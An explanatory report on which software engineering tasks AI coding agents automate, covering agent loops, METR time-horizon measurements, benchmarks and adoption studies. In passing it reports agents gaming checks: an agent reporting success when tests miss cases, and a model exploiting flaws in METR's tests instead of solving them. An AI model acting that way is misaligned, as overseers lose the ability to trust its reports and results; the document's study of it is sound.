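# Which software engineering tasks AI coding tools automate, and why the engineers who build them are among the most exposed

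## What do software engineers do, and what kinds of AI coding tool do they use?

Software engineers design, build, test and maintain computer programs. AI coding tools do part of that work using a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text and code to generate both. The first such tool to become widely used, in 2022, suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. By late 2026, engineers can give a tool a written request and get back a working change to a program, including tests. Software was one of the first fields to adopt such tools on a large scale, and some engineers, at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the tools as well as use them. How much of the job the tools can take over depends on what it involves, and writing code is a smaller part of it than outsiders tend to think.

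### One feature, from request to release

Suppose the accountant of an online shop wants to download each month's orders as a spreadsheet. The engineers receive the request as an issue, an entry of a sentence or two in a shared list of work. An engineer first clarifies the request with the accountant, settling whether "orders" includes refunded ones, whether the file should contain customers' addresses and, if so, who may download it. The engineer then designs the feature, deciding whether the site should build the file immediately or overnight and which existing parts of the program the new code can use.

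The engineer then types the code into plain-text files. A project's files and their full history make up a repository. The engineer works on a branch, a separate line of the code, so that unfinished changes don't disturb colleagues. The engineer also writes tests, short programs that run the new code on known input and compare the result with the right answer. One test might feed in three invented orders and check that three rows come out.

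When a piece of the work is ready, the engineer saves it as a commit, which is a bundle of related changes with a short description. The team can undo a commit later. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) treat the commit as the basic unit of version control, the system that records every change to a project.

The engineer now opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. *About pull requests*, a guide from GitHub, where a great many teams keep their code, describes how automated checks run the tests, colleagues comment line by line, and the author revises. This checking of a change by a person or tool other than its author is called code review. In the shop's case, a reviewer might notice that any customer who guesses the right web address can download the accountant's file, a security hole that no test checked for. Once the reviewer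 is satisfied, someone merges the change.

The accountant still can't download anything until the team publishes a release, a version of the software packaged for users, usually with a number and notes on what is new. GitHub's *About releases* describes releases as "deployable software iterations". A website may release several times a day and a phone app every few weeks, so one release can contain many pull requests or a single one. Two weeks after the release, a customer called "Smith, Jones and Sons" places an order. The comma in the name pushes every later entry in that row one column to the right, and the accountant files a new issue. Because a merge alone is weak evidence that the work was sound, Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracks merged pull requests to find later ones that repair them.

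Software developers spend well under half their time writing code by each estimate below, though the share depends on who is asked and what counts as coding. An engineer in the interview study *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said, "Writing code isn't the slow bit, it never was." For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft in the summer of 2024, before coding agents were common, to divide their week among sixteen activities. Coding new features took about 11%, meetings and other communication 12%, debugging 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. The rest went to activities such as security rules, customer support and documentation. The survey listed writing tests and tidying old code separately, which lowers the coding figure. *The AI-Native Developer* (Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2026) gives about 14%, but apparently from the same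 2024 answers, so it is not a newer measurement. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a much smaller group of 21 developers put writing code at 29%.

### Three generations of tool

Autocomplete tools came first. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, and Demirer and colleagues call it the first widely adopted coding assistant of its kind. The engineer starts a line of code, or writes a comment describing the next lines, and the tool suggests code to accept or ignore. Chatbots followed with the release of ChatGPT that November. Programmers copied code back and forth between the chat and their editor until September 2023, when Copilot and a rival editor, Cursor, put the chat inside the editor. Demirer and colleagues do not count chat as a separate generation of coding tool, because people use chatbots on many platforms and for many purposes besides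 coding.

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, edit code, run programs and react to the results. An interactive agent works alongside an engineer who watches and redirects it. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, date the breakthrough of interactive agents to February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code. They also say that agents became much more reliable that November, with the model Claude Opus 4.5, and were much easier to adopt after that.

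Autonomous agents take a task and return finished work. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. An engineer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent runs in the cloud, where it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. The engineer then gets a notification. OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can also work this way. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, reports that most changes to his own projects now arrive as pull requests opened by agents, and calls the pull request "my unit of work".

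Engineers still use the older generations of tools alongside the newer ones. "Interactive" and "autonomous" describe a way of working more than a product. In Claude Code, the difference is a setting. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the engineer must approve every file edit and command in manual mode, while in automatic mode a second program screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. In recent versions, sessions start in automatic mode. The engineer can still interrupt at any moment.

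Some agents now start work without a request. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of an hourly job that looks for new bug reports, has agents try several fixes in parallel and has another agent judge the fixes. Vendors also promote their tools for work other than writing code. Liffen and Holleran (2026), in *Beyond code generation*, present GitHub's Copilot as a tool for planning, review and investigating faults in running software. Their page is marketing, though they concede in its summary that "Writing code got faster. The work around it didn't."

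### Inside an agent's loop

A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program around it, often called a harness, turns it into an agent by carrying out the requests in that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. At each step, the model produces either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The cycle ends when the model produces a message to the user.

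Take the comma that broke the accountant's spreadsheet. A typical run might go like this:

1. The engineer types a description of the fault. The harness passes it on, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model requests a list of the project's files, then the contents of the file that builds the spreadsheet, then the existing tests.
3. It writes a short plan: put quotation marks around every entry, so that a comma inside a name no longer starts a new column, and add a test with such a name.
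4. It produces the edit, and the harness applies it.
5. It requests a test run. The new test passes, but an old one fails, because it expects plain names without quotation marks.
6. The error message goes back to the model, which narrows the change to entries that contain a comma and requests another run.
7. All tests pass. The model writes a summary for the engineer, and the loop stops.

The loop is simple. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small teaching agent called Ark, whose central loop takes 18 lines of code and whose standing instructions take 33. One instruction forbids the model from changing a file it has not read, a rule Valente added after seeing the model do that. Most of the agent's skill comes from the model. Valente first tried two freely available models in Ark, but switched to a commercial one because they did not reliably follow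 the format or produce usable edits.

The model keeps no memory between steps of the loop, so the harness has to resend the history each time, and that history has a maximum length. When a long job reaches the limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost. The agent also corrects itself against whatever it can check. If no test covers refunded orders, an agent can leave them out of the spreadsheet, see every test pass and report success. This is why Anthropic advises engineers to define "done" in measurable terms, such as a number of passing tests.

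### Tasks and jobs

Fixing the comma is one task within the occupation of software engineer. An occupation is a set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, and a software engineer's tasks range from interviewing the accountant to repairing last month's release. A tool can take over one task completely and leave most of the occupation unchanged.

Within a task, AI can help a person do the work (augmentation) or do it in the person's place (automation). Demirer and colleagues define both precisely. Without AI, an hour of an engineer's effort at some stage produces one unit of output. Augmentation multiplies that output by a factor *B* greater than 1. Under partial automation, the AI produces a quantity *a*, but a person must review the output before it counts. If the person spends *h* hours reviewing and can review *φ* units an hour, the usable output is min(*a*, *φh*), the smaller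 of what the AI produces and what the person can review. For example, if an agent opens ten pull requests and an engineer can review three an hour for two hours, six count and four wait. Under full automation, the output needs no review, which is equivalent to letting *φ* grow without limit.

With these definitions they place each generation of tool along the path from code to release:

| Tool | Code and files | Commits and pull requests | Projects and releases |
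|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Augments the writing of code | No role | No role |
| Interactive agent | Partial automation | Augmentation | No role |
| Autonomous agent | Partial or full automation | Partial or full automation | No role |

The table is a simplification, as they acknowledge, because one product can fit either of the lower rows, depending on how closely the engineer supervises it. The last column is the most likely to become outdated, since vendors now offer agents for planning and for looking after software once it is running.

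Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or is doing. Displacement means that a worker loses their job or some of their pay. If AI could do half of the shop engineers' tasks, the shop might let some of them go. It might also keep them all and build the features that have sat in the issue list for years, or the engineers might spend the freed hours reviewing what the agents produce. Exposure is the same in all of these cases, so it cannot by itself predict which will happen.

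### How researchers measure the effects

In a randomised trial, chance decides which people get the tool or which tasks they can use it for. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR randomly assigned each issue to a group where the developer could use AI or one where they could not. This makes it unlikely that keen users or easy tasks are concentrated in one group, so a difference in working time suggests that the tool caused it. Small trials can still produce unbalanced groups. In METR's trial, the issues in the AI group were slightly harder, and the analysis had to correct for this. Trials are also expensive, and slow enough that the tools they test may be out of date by the time the results appear.

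Researchers who cannot assign tools at random compare people who adopt them with similar people who do not, and follow both over time. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, tracks developers before and after agents arrive in their projects and subtracts the change among developers in projects without agents. If reviews are getting shorter everywhere, the subtraction removes that trend from the estimated effect of agents. A fair comparison is hard to find because engineers may take up a tool just as they start a busy project, and many apparent non-adopters now use AI privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore match each adopter with someone who was about equally active in the same calendar week one year earlier. This deals with the hidden users but means comparing two different years. Studies of this kind can cover a hundred thousand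 people at their normal work, but they can never fully rule out that adopters differed in some unmeasured way.

A benchmark tests the AI without the engineer. It is a fixed set of automatically scored tasks, so anyone can compare a new model's score with those of older ones. Valente made a small benchmark from the code of an invented online shop, with ten tasks such as adding a way to sort products by price. The agent sees some of the tests, and others stay hidden until it has finished. In one task, the agent had to make the shop reject orders without a valid customer. Its fix passed every visible test but failed a hidden one that used a customer record with no identity number, because the program stopped with the wrong kind of error. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but their tasks and correct answers are defined in advance, so the agent doesn't have to find out what is needed by talking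 to someone such as an accountant.

Some evidence comes from self-reports. JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming software, asked over 15,000 professional developers what share of their code agents write. Surveys can cover private projects and things that logs don't record, such as how tiring the work is. But people misjudge their own time, and those who answer may be unusual. Kumar and colleagues invited 6,000 developers and received 484 complete replies. Answers also depend on what the survey asks. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) examines a survey that asked engineers how many hours their own AI tool had saved or lost them. That question leaves out the strain, which one respondent described as "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired," and the time engineers spent on AI-written material from colleagues.

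## Which programming tasks can AI complete when tested?

The best public models of late 2026 succeed about half the time at programming tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, provided the instructions are clear and the result can be checked automatically. They do worse when success is a matter of judgement, and code that passes every test may still not be good enough for a project's engineers to accept. Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of benchmark. METR, which also ran the randomised trial of developers, grades tasks by how long they take people, while other benchmarks test whether an agent can fix real bugs from public software projects.

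### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, and the version METR (2026) released in January has 228. The tasks range from single steps that take a person a second to projects of more than 20 hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

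METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If no one has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

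The model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Models pass most of the short tasks and fewer of the long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The exponent *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which (*t*/*h*)ᵝ equals one quarter.

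The two horizons can differ greatly. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those figures imply a shallow curve, with a *β* of about 0.6, which predicts success on 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. An engineer who can accept one failure in five could therefore give the model tasks of about an hour, far shorter than the headline figure of 12 hours.

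An AI agent's "time horizon" is the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate, not the time it can work alone (METR, 2026). When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Their success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

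### METR's update of November 2026

In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. By May 2026, models had so nearly exhausted METR's task list that METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that should take people far longer and open-ended tasks that a program cannot score.

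On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. In an optimisation task, the agent has to improve a number, such as a program's running time, and can measure its progress after each attempt. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on one such task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which is a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

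The results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, states that the staff considered none of the designs useful. METR's own rating is milder, with newer models such as Opus 5.5 at "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier at "clearly below the bar". In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

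It is hard to tell how fast models are improving at such work. The new suite has only a few judgement tasks, and most of its human completion times are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks with hard-to-verify answers, because the training methods behind it are less suited to them.

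### From SWE-bench Verified to FrontierCode 2.0

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses faults that engineers in public projects have already fixed. According to Epoch AI, the model receives the code from before the fix, along with the issue that reported the fault, and has to write the change. The changed code should then pass a first set of tests that failed before the original fix and a second set that already passed. If the online shop's comma fault were in the benchmark, the first set would include a test with an order from "Smith, Jones and Sons", and the second would include the older tests with plain names.

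AI companies regularly cited their scores on this benchmark as a sign of progress. In February 2026, however, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. Many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

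Tests taken from a pull request can reject correct code. OpenAI explains in a post on coding evaluations that engineers write these tests to check their own change, without every other valid solution in mind. For example, a test might call a function by the name the original engineer chose, even though the issue never mentions that name. An agent that fixes the fault but names the function differently then fails.

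The opposite error, in which bad code passes the tests, was also common. For a study published in March, METR (2026) asked maintainers, the engineers who decide what joins a project's main code, to review changes written by AI. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 changes, according to the technology news site The Decoder. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in such decisions. Many of the changes The Decoder describes were rejected for functional errors rather than style, and did not fix the underlying problem.

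METR does not regard this as a basic limit on what agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human authors, had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments. But the study does undermine the assumption that an agent scoring 60% can handle 60% of real issues.

In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The similarity to METR's "roughly half" is a coincidence, because METR's figure covers older agents and counts only changes that had already passed the tests.

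### How precise are the longest horizons?

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally. METR had just doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but the January suite still had only 31, so a few results could change the estimate substantially.

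In March, METR reported that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of optimisation tasks, a type of work at which Opus 4.6 was particularly good. The model might also have seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

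The fitted curve can also distort the estimate. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons after changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model now had more successes, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The published figures may therefore overstate the models' ability on long tasks and understate it on short ones.

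Human timings are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so the tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR's analyst is very unsure of this correction. Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to exploit flaws in the test instead of solving the task.

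The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because an error that changes all the human times by the same factor also changes every model's horizon by the same factor, which doesn't affect the trend. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

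Equal multiples of the time horizon may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. All the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, which makes it more impressive than the same multiple would have been earlier.

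Critics also wanted METR to use longer tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that the chart cut off the top of the range for Opus 4.6, where the model might have been a year ahead of the trend. In March, Cotra warned that colleagues might struggle to create suitable tasks and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast in January had been 24 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, far closer to the January forecast, although it used different and harder tasks.

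Cotra also doubts that the measure will remain meaningful for tasks this long. Several people cannot usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but a month-long project usually splits into parts, such as a shop's checkout page and its stock list. An agent that can do two weeks' work might therefore manage a project of any size by dividing it up, although Cotra expects this would probably not fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

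### Are the test tasks too tidy?

METR's tasks are self-contained, with precise instructions and a result that a program can score, unlike the accountant's request for a spreadsheet. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects mainly to this tidiness, but also questions the human completion times and whether some tasks had leaked into training data. Models from early 2025 succeeded less than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks.

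METR concedes much of this. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work and says that agents did worse on the messier ones. It also advises readers to compare a two-hour horizon with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project would often finish sooner, so a 27-hour horizon corresponds to less than 27 hours of that person's work. METR still defends the trend. In later work on other fields, it found similar exponential growth, though the horizons differed greatly in length.

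METR also tested the objection in its *Research Update* (2025), in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted real issues from large public projects. METR ran the human engineers' tests on the code and had people review it. Across 18 tasks, the code often worked but could not go into the project as it stood because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality. The sample is small and the model is old, but the finding agrees with the maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, and both suggest that automatic scoring overstates what agents can do.

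The largest estimate of the gap comes from an investor. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the data gave horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

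Those ratios are uncertain because METR did not measure the long horizons in the comparison; Naam inferred them from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks in the company data may have been impossible, which would make the real horizons look too short. But the direction of the gap is hard to dispute. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and METR's move towards open-ended tasks is a response to the same problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed that move and was not surprised by the weaker results.

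### Tasks that agents do reliably, sometimes and poorly

Agents are most reliable at self-contained tasks that would take a person up to about an hour and have a clear test of success. Opus 4.6 had reached that level by February 2026, and the length of task agents can complete has doubled several times since. METR still sees models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. Agents have also become reliable at some optimisation work. On four public tasks of this kind, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time.

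A precise description of a task can matter more than how long the task would take a person. Cotra lists three projects that agents built, with flaws, though each would take a person weeks or months: a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into computer instructions) and a version of a large game for a new platform. The right result for such projects is unusually well defined. Agents building a compiler, for instance, can follow a published definition of the language and test the compiler on many existing programs.

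Success is less consistent on ordinary programming tasks that would take a person more than a day. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's earlier suite, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Scores on FrontierCode 2.0 suggest that success is also mixed at writing changes a maintainer would merge without further work.

Agents do poorly when they have to decide what is worth building or measuring, and when their work has to satisfy an experienced colleague. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general ranking of models, met its standard for an employee.

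## Which tasks do engineers hand over in practice?

Developers hand over much the same work that agents do well in tests: writing code to a plan, adding tests, fixing simple bugs and updating documentation. They decide for themselves what to build and when a change is ready to ship. Two surveys taken a year apart show this division, although agents were more involved in planning by 2026. Agents have also spread quickly through public projects, but much of their use is not recorded there.

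### Suitable and unsuitable tasks in 2025

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. All had at least three years' professional experience. The researchers recruited the survey group through public AI projects to reach enthusiasts, so the group's doubts about agents are stronger evidence than its praise.

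The respondents described tasks in their own words, and the researchers counted how many found each one suitable or unsuitable for an agent. For simple tasks, 33 said suitable and 1 said unsuitable. The counts were 28 to 2 for carrying out a well-defined plan, 27 to 2 for writing new code, 20 to 0 for documentation and 19 to 2 for tests. The balance reversed for complex tasks (3 to 16), fitting changes into existing or old code (3 to 17) and business logic (2 to 15), which means an organisation's own rules, such as whether a shop's "orders" include refunded ones. Twelve people said agents could not replace human expertise or decisions, and nobody said they could.

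Opinion on debugging depended on how clear the fault was. Simple fixes scored 12 to 3, but debugging in general scored only 12 to 8. One respondent praised agents' work on faults where "I could point it to a specific failing test", while another had seen them get stuck in loops. These counts are rough because they leave out people who didn't mention a task. Only 20 of the 99 respondents, for example, volunteered documentation as suitable.

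The 13 developers under observation gave their agents little work at a time, with a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had written plans of about 70 steps with an agent's help, but neither let it carry out more than six steps at once. Nine developers, all working in fields they knew, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working outside their expertise, closely watched the agent's decisions and the running program but did not necessarily read the code.

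### The division of work in 2026

In August and September 2026, Ververs and colleagues asked survey respondents to rate who should do each of 19 activities, on a five-point scale from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". Of the 242 respondents who gave usable answers, 171 used coding agents at least monthly.

Among these users, 86% wanted a person to decide, alone or with some help from the agent, whether a change is ready to ship, and 83% wanted the same for deciding what a task must achieve. 84% would leave throwaway prototypes mainly or entirely to the agent, as would 78% for mechanical fixes and clean-up, 70% for tracing how existing code works, and 66% for writing and testing a change. Users were evenly split on who should review a change for problems, with 36% choosing the person, 36% the agent and 28% both.

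To see what had changed, the researchers compared these answers with the 2025 writings of four prominent early adopters. Those four still decided themselves which information mattered for a task and how to split work into pieces small enough for a person to review. Users in 2026 regarded both activities as shared with the AI. Four bloggers are a small baseline, but both shifts are in planning, where Huang and colleagues' respondents had been most divided.

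The 69 people who did not use agents regularly wanted humans to do more of the work in nearly every activity than regular users did. For example, 59% of them wanted a person to do most or all of the coding and checking, compared with 15% of regular users. Experience may build trust, or people who distrust agents may avoid them, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The sample came from the researchers' contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who gave a country worked in Germany. German and other respondents gave similar answers, so geography probably matters little. A bigger limitation is that the survey asked who *should* do the work, rather than who does it. For an unfamiliar and subtle task, 78% of users said they would rather work through it together with the agent than divide it up. In the 2025 observations, however, it was the developers doing unfamiliar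 work who let the agent lead.

### What usage data adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. *Seven Months In* (2026), a commentary on the report, puts Claude's share of the latter at about 80%. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction.

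The mix of work also changed over those seven months. Debugging fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operations, which includes running and deploying software, rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis together roughly doubled, to around 20%. Debugging's share may have fallen only because other uses grew faster, so agents didn't necessarily fix fewer bugs.

The choice of tool affects how much people delegate. In its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions that produced scripts and short pieces of code scored about half a point higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat app and Cowork, its agent for general office work. Across all kinds of output, about two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the same tasks in Claude Code, and a gap remained even when the model was the same. Coding has been moving out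 of the chat window, according to The Decoder's account of Anthropic's figures for February. All these data come from one vendor's customers, who include hobbyists and people in other professions.

### Traces of agents on GitHub

Agents leave traces in public projects. A file called CLAUDE.md holds standing instructions for Claude Code, a commit may name an agent as co-author, a branch name may start with "copilot/", and a pull request may carry an agent's label. For *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for such traces of 63 agents in 128,018 public GitHub projects. They chose active projects with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and 10 stars, which are bookmarks from other users.

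By 21 February 2026, 12.1% of the projects had files for an agent or a setting that kept such files out of the repository. Of the remaining projects, 11.5% had agent-assisted commits. Together, these two groups make up 22.2% of all projects, which is the researchers' cautious estimate of agent use.

The high estimate, 28.7%, tries to include projects that use agents but have no visible agent commits. Only 61% of the projects with agent files had visible agent commits. If agent commits are equally hard to see in projects without files, the 11.5% found there is only 61% of the true figure, which would be about 18.9%. The assumption is shaky because some projects with agent files may have tried an agent once and given up.

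The researchers checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand and found that at most about 1% were clear false alarms. Missed use is the larger problem. Autocomplete leaves no trace, Codex does not sign its commits, and any developer can switch off the co-author line or commit an agent's work by hand. The list of projects also dates from August 2025, so it leaves out newer ones, and young projects adopt agents most. Of the youngest tenth, 26% had agent files, compared with 8% of the oldest. The researchers suspect that use is higher still inside companies, because employers pay for it.

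A trace also doesn't show how much the agent did. Larger projects were more likely to have agent files, but agents contributed to a smaller share of their commits. In a sample of 790 commits by Claude Code, 36% added features, 30% fixed faults, 11% changed documentation, 7% were routine maintenance and 5% were only tests. In an earlier study of human commits, 17% added features and 31% were routine maintenance. Part of the difference may be because the projects that use agents are young. Older kinds of bot also already do much of the routine maintenance.

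### AIDev and its pull requests

Many studies of autonomous agents use one collection of pull requests, AIDev. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), Li, Zhang and Hassan built it by searching GitHub for pull requests with traces of any of five agents. They found 456,535 up to 22 June 2025, 90% of them from OpenAI's Codex, which was then five weeks old. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes a later version with 932,791. Most research uses a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars.

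In that smaller part, 43% of the pull requests add features, 24% fix bugs and 12% change documentation, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). Only about 1% concern the automated pipelines that test and deploy code.

AIDev is a poor guide to which agents people use. Claude Code accounts for 459 of its 33,596 pull requests, but Robbes and colleagues found that Claude and Copilot together made up more than half of all adoptions. The two sources cover different dates, and some agents' pull requests are easier to identify than others'. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin, an agent made by Cognition, act through their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the developer's account. This also makes supervision harder to measure. About 24% of the pull requests received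 a formal review, but a developer who reads an agent's work before merging it may leave no record of the review.

A few heavy users dominate the totals. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that one project supplied 39% of a pool of 19,403 AIDev pull requests. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 2,361 projects over three months in mid-2025 and found a median of one or two agent pull requests per project. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors had taken part in any agent pull request. These figures describe early adoption, since AIDev ends in August 2025, before the more reliable models of that November.

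### Core and occasional contributors

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, compared core developers, who do most of a project's work, with occasional contributors. They collected 9,427 closed agent pull requests from mid-2025 and earlier, involving 1,701 developers. They defined core developers as roughly the top fifth by share of a project's pull requests written or reviewed.

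Core developers and occasional contributors both had a median of two agent pull requests per developer, but a few occasional contributors used agents far more, which raised that group's mean to 6.1, compared with 3.7 for core developers. Core developers concentrated on tests and documentation, which together made up 43% of their accepted agent work. Occasional contributors spread theirs almost evenly over features, fixes, tests and documentation. The share for tests, 22% for core developers, is much higher than in the Claude Code sample, partly because a pull request could have several labels while each Claude commit had only one.

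Core developers and occasional contributors both accepted about three quarters of the agents' contributions without changing the code. But when the same developer had assigned and merged the work, occasional contributors skipped all automated checks 19% of the time, compared with 11% for core developers.

### Programming languages new to the developer

Agents may also widen the range of work a developer takes on. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, ask whether Claude Code leads people to use programming languages that are new to them. A chatbot's suggestions are most useful to someone who can already read the language, whereas a developer using an agent only has to say what they want and verify the result. Developers could then use some languages that were not worth learning for a single project.

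Quispe, who did the work while at Microsoft and GitHub, and Xu, of GitHub, followed 5,346 developers for 28 months. They dated adoption by a developer's first commit that named Claude as co-author, and compared early adopters with later adopters who had not yet started. In the month of adoption, the number of languages a developer used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. That average is below one because it includes months with no visible programming. Developers also started 1.2 more new languages than usual that month, about four times the normal rate. Specialists in a few languages started two to three times as many new languages as equally active generalists.

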